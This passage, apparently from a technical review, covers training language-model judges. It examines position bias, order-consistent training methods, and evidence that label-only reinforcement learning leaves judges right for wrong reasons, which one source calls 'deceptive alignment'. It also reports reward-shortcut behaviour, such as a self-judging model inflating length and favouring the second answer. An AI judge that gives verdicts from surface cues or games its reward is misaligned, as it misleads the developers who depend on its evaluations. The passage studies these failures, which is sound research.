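| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained as a judge | 67.4 | 42.3 | +25.1 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 38.2 | 62.8 | −24.6 |
| J1 8B, one order per training pair | 48.3 | 59.4 | −11.1 |
| J1 8B, both orders | 63.1 | 51.4 | +11.7 |
| J1 70B, both orders | 68.9 | 72.6 | −3.7 |

The untrained Llama model was right in both orders on 32.3% of the pairs. It was therefore right only in one order on about 35% and right only in the other on about 10%. Fair tosses would split these cases evenly, and with 350 pairs chance can't explain such a lopsided split. (The published columns don't add up exactly, so these shares are approximate.)

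Training shrank J1 8B's position preference but didn't remove it. EvalPlanner, which used a different training recipe, ended with a preference about as strong as the untrained model's but in the opposite direction. In J1 70B, the difference between positions is small enough to be chance. Its remaining inconsistency, about 21%, could come from something like coin tosses, where the verdict depends on details unrelated to quality, or from position preferences that vary from pair to pair and cancel out. The verdicts aren't literally random, because all these judges used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word.

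Equal accuracies rule out a position preference only if the better answers are mostly in one position. On PPE Correctness the answers are in random order, so the untrained Llama model's nearly equal accuracies there don't show that it has no preference.

Other judges trained by reinforcement learning also show order effects too large to come from random guessing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that swapping every pair changed the accuracy of a 7B Reward Reasoning Model by 46.2 points on the instruction-following part of PPE. The accuracy of two 7B versions of RM-R1 shifted by 11.9 and 9.9 points on InfoBench.

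The word "randomly" in Xu and colleagues' conclusion is therefore wrong for many judges, but the rest of the conclusion is better supported. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. We would expect this if judges choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better. A judge that does this isn't assessing the answers any more than one that chooses at random, and training it to ignore position doesn't teach it which answer is right.

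### Weak preferences for the better answer

A judge can also lean towards the better answer and still change its verdict. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe each verdict with two numbers: $\theta$, the judge's preference for one particular answer, and $\beta$, its preference for the first position. The log-odds of choosing that answer are

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = 2\theta - 2\beta,$$

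depending on where the answer appears. Adding the two equations gives $\theta = (\ell_{\text{first}} + \ell_{\text{second}})/4$, and subtracting them gives $\beta = (\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}})/4$. A single order reveals only the sum of $\theta$ and $\beta$.

Suppose a judge chooses an answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Then its preference for the answer, $\theta$, is about 0.24, and its preference for the first position, $\beta$, is about 0.45. The judge does prefer this answer, and would choose it 62% of the time without the position effect, but its usual verdict changes with the order because its preference for the first position is stronger.

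The gains from voting are some evidence that weak preferences are common. The trained 7B judge of Xu and colleagues was right in both orders on 56.9% of JudgeBench. Taking the majority verdict of several outputs raised this to 62.0% with 4 votes and 64.9% with 30. Voting doesn't help on pairs where the judge guesses at random or always picks the first answer, so the gain must come from pairs where it favours the right answer but doesn't choose it every time. For example, if a judge is right 60% of the time in each order, a single run gets both orders right 36% of the time, while a majority of 31 votes does so about 76% of the time. Other judges may benefit less. *ConsistRM* (2026) found that voting gave unstable gains with an untrained base model.

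Repeating the same comparison is a more direct test for guessing. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%. For each judge, the rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions, and a few came close to an even split. The unstable verdicts were concentrated in a minority of questions, even though Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality. The study is small, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the figures may mix order effects with chance.

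### Training on both orders at once

Developers usually try to make a judge less sensitive to order by changing the training data. They balance the labels so that A and B are correct equally often, or include every pair twice, once in each order. Xu and colleagues object that training still treats the two copies as separate, unconnected examples. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as equivalent versions of one problem.

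The judge's 32 outputs for each pair, 16 in each order, earn the label reward plus 0.5 for correct formatting or minus 0.5 for incorrect formatting. The advantage of an output with reward $R$ is then the sum of two terms:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \operatorname{mean}(\text{all 32})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{all 32})} + \frac{R - \operatorname{mean}(\text{own 16})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{own 16})}.$$

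The joint term compares the output with all 32 outputs, and the per-order term compares it with the 16 from the same order. The update changes the output's probability under the order that produced it, because the letter A may be right in one order and wrong in the other.

A judge that always names A gets all 16 verdicts right when the better answer comes first and all 16 wrong when it comes second. It would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO with a separate group for each order, because the rewards within each group are identical. In the joint group, half the verdicts are right, so the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training can discourage the judge from naming A when B is better.

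A less extreme judge might be right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other. The joint term is again +1 or −1. Adding the per-order terms gives:

| Order | Correct out of 16 | Advantage of a correct verdict | Advantage of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer first | 12 | +1.58 | −2.73 |
| Better answer second | 4 | +2.73 | −1.58 |

If a judge tosses fair coins and gets 8 out of 16 right in each order, both terms are +1 or −1, and the joint term only repeats the per-order term. The distinctive signal in EIS-GRPO therefore works against position preferences, although Xu and colleagues present the method as a remedy for guessing.

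The training set has 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and ReClor, a set of logical reading-comprehension questions. Training CompassJudger-7B on these pairs produced a judge called J4R. Its average consistent accuracy over PPE, JudgeBench and a new benchmark was 50.4%. The starting model scored 43.6%, the 14B version of RM-R1 46.1% and the 32B version 51.8%.

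### Where the gain comes from

Xu and colleagues also trained CompassJudger-7B on the same pairs with ordinary GRPO. The first two columns below show their JudgeBench results. The last two follow from these if every output contained a valid verdict. Pairs wrong in both orders are those the judge decided consistently but incorrectly. Average accuracy over the two orders is consistent accuracy plus half the inconsistent share, because a judge whose choice changes with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders.

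| Training | Right in both orders | Consistency | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.1 | 68.9 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
| Balanced labels | 52.0 | 73.4 | 21.4 | 65.3 |
| Duplicated pairs, same number of updates | 51.1 | 76.0 | 24.9 | 63.1 |
| Duplicated pairs, twice the training time | 51.7 | 77.7 | 26.0 | 62.9 |
| Joint term only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 20.3 | 64.4 |
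| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 81.1 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

EIS-GRPO is best on both published measures. It beats balanced labels by 4.9 points in consistent accuracy, or 17 of the 350 pairs. The joint term alone barely helps. Xu and colleagues explain that it too weakly reinforces correct verdicts in an order where the judge usually fails. In the example above, such a verdict would get +1 from the joint term alone and +2.73 from the sum. The sum also makes the advantages about twice as large as in any of the controls, so a larger effective step might account for part of the gain.

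In the derived columns, the share of pairs the judge decided inconsistently fell by 12 percentage points, but the share it got right in both orders rose by only about 8 points. The share it got wrong in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3%. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, well within the sampling error for 350 pairs. Most of the improvement in consistent accuracy therefore comes from the judge choosing the same answer in both orders more often, and little comes from it getting better at telling which answer is better.

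The new benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, is a larger test, with 1,483 pairs covering multi-step reasoning, mathematics, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. Xu and colleagues sampled answers mostly from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to questions it sometimes gets wrong. For each question they paired a correct and an incorrect answer of nearly equal length, so that length would be little help in telling which was correct. About a fifth of the pairs use questions from ReClor's validation set, which should favour a judge trained on ReClor.

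Here consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, and the share judged wrongly in both orders rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. Consistency, the sum of the two, rose from 68.6% to 80.5%. Average accuracy went from 53.4% to 54.8%, still close to chance. A judge with the same consistency whose repeated choices were unrelated to quality would be right in both orders on about 40% of the pairs, only about 5 points below J4R's 45%.

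### A reward for being right in both orders

In one version of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues give a reward of 1 only when the judge is correct in both orders of the same pair, which random guessing achieves a quarter of the time. A judge that always names A is correct in only one order, so its reward is always 0 and it learns nothing from the pair, whereas the joint term of EIS-GRPO would still discourage the habit.

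The result resembles J4R's. On PPE Correctness, the both-order reward raised the 8B judge's consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9% and lowered the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy fell slightly in each order, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. The judge therefore got more pairs right in both orders without getting more verdicts right overall. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose to about 27%, from between 21% and 24% depending on which published columns one uses.

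On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, but the accuracies in the two answer orders were still 12 points apart, at 52.3% and 64.6%. This version of the judge still preferred one position, apparently the opposite of the one preferred by the judge trained on both orders with the ordinary reward.

### Judging one answer at a time

J1's pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't change with the order, though it can tie. At 8B, it was correct on 57.7% of the JudgeBench pairs and tied on 8.0%, while the best pairwise version of the same size had a consistent accuracy of 45.4%. At 70B, both designs scored 60.0%. The pointwise judge tied on 16.6% of the pairs, and the pairwise judge changed its verdict on 20.6%.

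Counting each tie as half correct makes the pointwise figures comparable with average accuracy over the two orders. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge then scores 58.5% and the ordinary 8B pairwise judge 58.8%. At 70B, they score 71.9% and 72.6%. The pointwise format removes the effect of answer order, but on this large benchmark it doesn't help the judge recognize the better answer.

Scoring can have order effects of its own. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score answers against a written rubric and found that rearranging the rubric could change which answer scored highest. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure, the top answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Averaging scores over several arrangements reduces this problem but requires more runs.

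### What a consistent verdict can establish

A verdict that changes when the two answers are swapped is strong evidence against a judge, because one of its choices must be wrong and something other than quality decided at least that one. An unchanged verdict is much weaker evidence in the judge's favour. On ReasoningJudgeBench, CompassJudger-7B was right on 55% of the pairs where it chose the same answer in both orders, and on 56% of such pairs after EIS-GRPO had made it far more consistent.

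Comparing different models gives the same result. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent on 72.9% of ReasoningJudgeBench and J4R on about 81%. If every changed verdict came from fair coin tosses, DeepSeek-R1 would be guessing on 54% of the pairs and J4R on 38%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was right in both orders on 58.5% of the pairs, against 45.0% for J4R. GPT-4.1 was about as consistent as J4R, at 81.7%, but was right in both orders on 59.7%.

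A judge that always prefers the longer answer also passes the swap test every time, so methods that reward agreement without labels risk rewarding this kind of bias. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write answers and to judge them. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares every pair several times, and the answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win. A judgment earns +1 if it agrees with this ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. The judge can therefore earn full reward by consistently applying any rule, even one unrelated to quality.

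Ou and colleagues prevent two such rules by swapping the order in half of the comparisons and limiting the influence of length. When they removed the swapping, the judge came to prefer the second answer. If each pair appears in only one order, always choosing the second answer can produce a ranking with no contradictions, so the reward does not discourage it. When they trained on summaries without the length control, the model's average output grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations.

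## The view that label-only training makes the reasons worse

In February 2026 two groups argued that label-only training pushes judges towards crude rules that happen to predict the labels. They claimed that verdicts stay as good or improve slightly, while the rationales become less connected to what makes one answer better. Both groups tested this by comparing each rationale with reasons that people or a stronger model had given for the same pair.

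The label reward ignores the rationale. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges that pick the right answer equally often earn the same reward, even if their reasons are very different. Rationales can therefore get worse without lowering the reward, although this doesn't mean they will.

Rewarding only the final answer, whatever the reasoning, does little harm in mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid working on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons, however, 44.2% of the correct verdicts from a 7B RM-R1 judge came with a flawed critique. The figure was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which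 is a specialized judge.

### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, calls a correct verdict with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A sympathizes and offers a few suggestions for recovering. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The label favours A for its empathy. The judge also chooses A, but because A's bulleted list is easy to scan.

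A second model, the meta-judge, decides whether a rationale gives the right reason. It receives the question, both answers, the judge's rationale and a reference judgment. It first extracts the decisive factors from the reference, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction, and leaves out generic comments. It then checks whether the rationale explicitly names those factors and answers yes or no. Its prompt tells it to reject vague rationales. When the reference points to a calculation error, for example, a rationale fails if it only calls the other answer more detailed or blames the tone.

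Let $m = 1$ if the rationale passes and 0 if it fails. Over a set of pairs,

$$S = \frac{\text{pairs with } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } m = 0}{\text{pairs with } \hat{l} = l}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{pairs with } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } m = 1}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The fidelity score is $F = a(1 - S)$, where $a$ is label accuracy and $S$ is spurious correctness. $S$ and $F$ can move in the same direction. If a judge starts to get harder pairs right, some of them for poor reasons, its $S$ may rise even though it gives a correct verdict with a good reason more often. A fall in $F$ is therefore a clearer sign than a rise in $S$ that a judge has got worse.

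The reference judgments come from two sources. For HelpSteer3, annotators explained their choices, and Gemini 3 Pro merged three explanations per pair into one, with instructions to follow the majority and to put objective errors ahead of matters of taste. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of PPE, have labels but no explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a justification for each label.

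### Before and after label-only training

Lai and colleagues trained judges from two Qwen3 models with the plain label reward, using proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO. The training pairs covered general requests, code and mathematics, and included the HelpSteer3 training set. Each cell below gives the percentage before and after training.

| Judge and benchmark | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
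|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B, PPE preferences | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B, PPE preferences | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |

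At 14B, the reasons clearly got worse after training. Out of every 100 HelpSteer3 pairs, the untrained model gave a correct verdict with a matching reason on about 44 and a correct verdict with a mismatched reason on about 30. After training, the numbers were 40 and 35. The fidelity score fell on all three benchmarks. HelpSteer3's test set has about 2,000 pairs, so each spurious-correctness figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the rise of 6.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pairs.

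The 8B judge doesn't show the same decline. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy improved by 6.5 points and its fidelity score by 3.7. Its fidelity fell by 0.6 points on PPE, which Lai and colleagues cite as another case of the same trade-off, but the drop is too small to support that reading. They report one trained judge of each size, so the difference between the 8B and 14B results could come from model size or from variation between training runs.

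The table also weakens the first half of the claim, that the judge becomes more accurate. The 14B judge gained only 1.4, 0.2 and 0.5 points of label accuracy, so it is fairer to say that its accuracy barely changed while its reasons got worse. Perhaps the 14B model had little left to learn from the labels, and training mostly changed how it reached verdicts it would have given anyway. The 8B judge had more to gain on RewardBench 2, and there its accuracy and its reasons improved together, but with only two judges this explanation is still a guess.

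Finished judges from other groups differ widely in spurious correctness. The 32B version of Reward Reasoning Model, which also learned from verdicts alone, has a label accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and a spurious correctness of 59.0%. The RM-R1 judge built on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct has almost the same accuracy, 75.1%, and a spurious correctness of 32.9%. This difference does not show in label accuracy, but it matters a good deal when such judges later train other models. The RM-R1 judge built on a DeepSeek-R1 distillation of the same size has a spurious correctness of 50.7%, so the starting model and any earlier training seem to matter at least as much as the reward. None of the three has a reported figure from before its training as a judge, so these results do not show that label-only training made the reasons worse.

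### Rationale consistency

The second measurement, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, counts how many of the human annotators' reasons a judge finds. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, 250 each from code, general requests, multilingual requests and science, and had GPT-5 break the annotators' explanations into separate points. GPT-5 also dropped vague remarks, merged duplicates and left out statements where the annotators contradicted each other. They kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

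The judge has to list its reasons in order of importance before it gives its verdict, and the evaluation uses the same fixed number for every model, such as five. Another model then compares the two lists and gives each match a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully expressed). Each human reason can match at most one of the judge's reasons, and the reverse, so a single broad remark can't collect credit for several points. Rationale consistency is the average share recovered over $N$ pairs:

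$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_k}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$ and $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. Unlike spurious correctness, this average includes pairs on which the verdict was wrong.

In one pair, a user asks for powerful advertisements, with a limit of 100, that tell people to play the game Tips in advance to relieve stress. The annotators preferred answer B and made four points: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A runs over 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, chose B. o3-mini's stated reasons were B's heading "Under 100 Characters", its emoji and its clearly labelled options. These matched none of the four points, because o3-mini relied on the heading for the length and did not count the characters. o3's reasons matched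 three of the points: A breaks the limit, never mentions Tips and includes the phrase about playing in advance. Over the whole benchmark, the two models have similar label accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower.

A judge can earn partial credit for a reason. In one pair, an answer tells a story with two characters called Hinata, one of them a dragon, and the annotators complained that the names confuse the reader. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned only that the answer had a Hinata dragon, which earned a quarter of a point. It missed the annotators' other two reasons, so it scored 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3%, for the pair.

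Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with GRPO on the label reward alone. Its rationale consistency fell by 16%, from 0.251 to 0.211. On a second benchmark, 207 pairs of creative writing with reasons from a different group of annotators, it fell by 30%, from 0.239 to 0.168. The judge's reasons were already a poor match for the annotators' before this training. It recovered about 1.1 of the average 4.4 reasons on a HelpSteer3 pair before training and about 0.9 after.

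The decline is also visible during training. Wang and colleagues compared this judge with one that they also rewarded for its reasons. The two received nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout, but the label-only judge's score for reasons dropped steadily and ended about 24% below the other's. They argue that the judge comes to rely on surface cues because using them takes less work than checking an answer carefully and earns almost the same reward. But the label reward doesn't penalize work, so this can't be the entire explanation. Careful checking must also have been no more reliable than the cues at predicting the label, at least for this judge on these pairs.

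The Qwen team call the result deceptive alignment, meaning that a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. The term originally described a model that has its own goal and behaves as its trainers want during training so that they won't change that goal. These experiments don't test for a hidden goal, and a judge that prefers bulleted lists is following a shortcut.

### How the reasons change

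To find out what replaced the lost reasons, Wang and colleagues sorted the items in the judges' lists. Before training, most items cited concrete evidence, such as the exact location of an error. After label-only training, more of them named a standard without locating any failure to meet it ("the code has a logical error") or offered a general impression ("Response B is more detailed"). They also had DeepSeek-R1 tag each item for seven flaws:

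- Style only: the item concerns format, length or tone and ignores content.
- Generic correctness: it calls one answer more correct without citing evidence.
- Generic relevance: it calls one answer more relevant without pointing to any part of it.
- One-sided praise: it praises one answer and doesn't compare it with the other.
- Unfalsifiable: nobody could confirm or refute it from the two answers.
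- Non sequitur: its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.
- Contradiction: it conflicts with another statement in the same rationale.

One-sided praise grew most, from 17.8% of the listed reasons to 62.0%. Reasons about style alone also became much more common, and unfalsifiable ones increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The numbers fit this explanation, but counting phrases can't establish what causes the verdict. The tags also apply to single items, so an item that praises A can count as one-sided praise even if the next item faults B and the list as a whole compares the answers.

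In one case from the same work, the judge's reasons scored lower after label-only training. A user wants a list of moves for a character in the video game Streets of Rage. The annotators faulted answer B for calling the setting "streets of anger", formatting its lists inconsistently and omitting a section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge noticed that A includes the section on unique abilities and got credit for one of the three points. After training, it praised A for its formatting, its spelling and for having all the required sections, faulted B for a grammatical error and a misspelt name, and scored zero. The remark about the misspelt name was true, and the one about the required sections came close to the annotators' third point but earned no credit because it didn't identify the missing section.

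The vocabulary of label-only judges is further evidence for this view. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares two judges trained in the same way, except that one also earned a reward when its critiques matched human ones. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, the label-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, against 4,436 for the other. It used "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the other more often used "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable". The comparison doesn't include an untrained judge, so the label-only judge may have lost vocabulary during training, or the other may have picked it up from the human critiques.

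### Whether the references are right

Both measures treat a rationale as bad when it differs from a reference, so their value depends on the quality of the references. This is most a problem for R-Align on the two benchmarks without human explanations, where Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references after being given the labels. It was instructed not to pick a winner itself and, if it found no important difference, to explain how minor factors such as tone or brevity justified the label. When a label is wrong or close to arbitrary, the reference is a polished argument for that label, and a judge that picks the same answer for a different reason is counted as spuriously correct.

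The same model also does the marking and is one of the judges tested. Its spurious correctness is 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE, the lowest of any model on all three. The pattern across benchmarks suggests that part of this is agreement with itself, because its score is best where it wrote the references alone and worst where people supplied the reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 in thinking mode shows a similar pattern, with 3.4% on RewardBench 2, 6.9% on PPE and 11.7% on HelpSteer3. RewardBench 2 is easier, which could account for its low figure, but on PPE even the best models match the labels only about 70% of the time. Strong models may simply agree with one another's reasons more readily than with people's.

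Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's marking with that of human annotators, who decided whether each rationale agreed with the reference on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs where the 14B model had chosen correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's marks matched theirs with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.904. That is good, but a marker that passed everything would score about 0.75 if a pass counts as the positive case, because about 60% of the 14B model's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pass. The annotators used the same references as Gemini 3 Pro, so their agreement shows that it can tell whether a rationale matches a reference. It doesn't show whether the reference gives the true reason, and the comparison didn't cover the references that Gemini 3 Pro wrote from the label.

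Human reasons do seem to help the marker. In a test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or flawed and asked several models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73.5% when it judged the critique directly and on 91.8% when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human's. The figures for GPT-5 mini were 49.0% and 85.7%. A sample of 49 is too small to separate methods with similar scores, but these gaps are large. They are a reason to give the HelpSteer3 results in R-Align more weight than the ones for RewardBench 2 and PPE.

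None of this should bias the before-and-after comparison very much. The trained judge and its starting model are scored against the same references by the same marker, so a harsh or odd reference lowers both scores. The comparison would mislead only if training changed something that the marker penalizes without making the reasons worse. For instance, a judge that began writing shorter rationales would name fewer factors and fail more often. The Qwen team guards against this by fixing the number of reasons, and their measure reassuringly moves in the same direction.

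### Several good reasons for one verdict

Two people can prefer the same answer for different and equally good reasons. Sun and colleagues object that a rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble the reference but rest on unchecked claims. Lai and colleagues accept that a pair can have several valid justifications. They reply that the best models have very low spurious correctness, so the reasons behind good preference data must be objective enough for capable judges to converge on them.

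The Qwen team's results make that reply harder to accept. On their measure, rationale consistency, the best of 19 recent models recovers only about 0.4 of the annotators' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro is in the leading group, and it passes R-Align's check on more than 94% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. R-Align requires the decisive factor, as Gemini 3 Pro summarized it, while rationale consistency requires everything on the annotators' list. In the advertisement example, the fourth point on that list was a fault in B, the answer the annotators preferred, so a judge could leave it out and still fully explain why B won.

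The measured share of a judge's correct verdicts that have bad rationales depends heavily on the method. R-Align and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* both measured this share for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, and one found 12.4% while the other found 26.1%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls a critique flawed if the overlap between the judge's main arguments and the human's has an F1 score of 0.5 or below. A statement that a quarter or a half of a judge's correct verdicts are spurious therefore means little without the definition used, and it is safer to compare judges under one definition.

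Wang, Liu and colleagues defend their measure as stable. When they used DeepSeek-R1 as the marker instead of a Qwen model, the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly across judges ($R^2 = 0.983$). The ranking of judges was also similar on the creative-writing benchmark (rank correlation 0.85), even though its pairs had different annotators and a different subject. These results show that the measure is repeatable, but both markers used the same human lists, so their agreement can't show that the lists contain all the good reasons. It would help to know what fraction of one annotator's reasons a second annotator recovers. If people reach only 0.5, a model at 0.4 is doing well. Wang, Liu and colleagues read the 0.4 as a sign that models still judge very differently from people and that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

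GPT-5 made the HelpSteer3 lists by breaking up the annotators' explanations, with instructions to keep only problems and errors. A reason that praises an answer can therefore match a list only if it implies a specific fault in the other answer, as the remark about unique abilities did. When label-only training turned most of a judge's reasons into praise, its rationale consistency was almost bound to fall, so the two findings are to some extent the same.

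Annotators for the creative-writing benchmark recorded each answer's strengths and weaknesses, and the merged lists include strengths such as a clear structure or accurate use of technical terms. If the fall on HelpSteer3 came only from a marker that ignores praise, it should be smaller on these pairs, but it was larger. The judge had trained on HelpSteer3 and not on creative writing, so the unfamiliar subject may have added to the loss, but the bias against praise can't be the main cause.

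### Later results

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the pattern with judges trained from the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Each judge lists the differences between the answers, marks them as material or immaterial, and turns the material ones into criteria. When training rewarded only the verdict, spurious correctness rose, and agreement between the judge's listed differences and the reference ones fell steadily over 200 training steps. The verdicts still earned about as much reward as under a combined reward.

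The references in *RightDiff* avoid one of R-Align's weaknesses, because the large Qwen model that wrote them did not see the label. Chen and colleagues used the label only afterwards, to discard judgments with the wrong verdict. They also discarded judgments containing quotations that did not appear in the answers. But before reinforcement learning, the judge had spent an epoch imitating 50,000 judgments by the same large model, so it started out unusually close to the references. Any further training that didn't reward closeness to that model would tend to lower its agreement with the references, even if the new reasons were equally good.

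Sun and colleagues try to score rationales without reference explanations. They split each rationale into individual claims and score it on soundness, coverage and decision support. Soundness measures whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can be no sounder than its weakest premise. Coverage measures whether the rationale deals with the important differences between the answers. Decision support measures whether the claims that survive these checks would settle the verdict even if everything the rationale left open favoured the other answer. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a rationale can't make up for false claims by making many of them.

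This addresses much of the objection about multiple valid reasons, since an unusual argument can score well if it is sound and sufficient. It still depends on a model's opinion, because a language model reads the pair and lists the important issues that a rationale should cover. That list is effectively a reference, though the model writes it without seeing the rationale or its verdict.

*Judging the Justification* also uses the Qwen team's seven flaw types, but reports rates of one-sided praise of only 3.6% and 1.7%. A share of 62% is evidently not typical of every judge that writes a rationale. These results don't directly contradict the Qwen team's, because Sun and colleagues trained their label-only judges by imitation and direct preference optimization on stored judgments. Those judges never went through the repeated cycle of writing and reward in which the Qwen team saw the reasons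 decline.

Con-J, the 2024 judge of Ye and colleagues, is still the main result against this view. It too learned from stored judgments, but its rationales improved. The people and models that graded them assessed each rationale on its merits and did not require it to match a particular list of reasons. The evidence for a decline comes from reinforcement learning on recent Qwen models, with rationales graded against references, and even there the 8B judge in R-Align showed little decline.

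## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If the label reward does nothing to keep a judge's reasons sound, the obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasons too. In early 2026 three groups did this by comparing each rationale with reasons that people or a stronger model had given for the same pair. S2J, from 2025, instead rewards the judge for solving the underlying problem. GRAM-R² trains the judge to imitate justifications from a model that was given the label.

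### Gates, partial credit and bonuses

The simplest rule is the one that Lai and colleagues use in R-Align. With $m = 1$ if the meta-judge accepts the rationale and 0 if it doesn't,

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } m = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A judge that prefers the sympathetic reply about the failed presentation because of its bulleted list earns 1 under the label reward and 0 under this one. Lai and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to grade their benchmark, but it was too expensive for the many checks that training needs. They compared four open models with it and chose OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose decisions agreed most closely with Gemini's (F1 scores between 83.5 and 90.7 on the three benchmarks).

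The Qwen team's reward gives partial credit. A Qwen model matches the judge's ordered list of reasons with the annotators' reasons, as in the measurement of rationale consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues then multiply the label reward by the average precision of the list, a measure from information retrieval:

$$R = R_{\text{label}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k h_k.$$

Here $n$ is the number of human reasons, $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. Then $P_1 = 1$ and $P_3 = 2/3$, so the judge earns (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. With matches at ranks 1 and 2 it would earn 0.50, and with matches at ranks 2 and 3 only 0.29. The judge therefore earns more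 by putting the reasons that mattered to the annotators first.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from January 2026, instead adds a bonus, in a method called RM-NLHF. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from the judge's critique and the human one, leaving out minor complaints, and measures their overlap as an F1 score. The reward is −1 for badly formatted output, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct verdict. A correct verdict also gets a bonus $\lambda$ of at most 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Wrong verdicts get no bonus because they almost always came with flawed critiques in the paper's own tests.

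The difference between these rules shows in the advantages. Take a group of eight outputs with six correct verdicts, three of them with a good reason and three with a poor one. Under GRPO, the advantages would be:

| Output | Number | Label reward | R-Align | RM-NLHF, with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good reason | 3 | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.12 |
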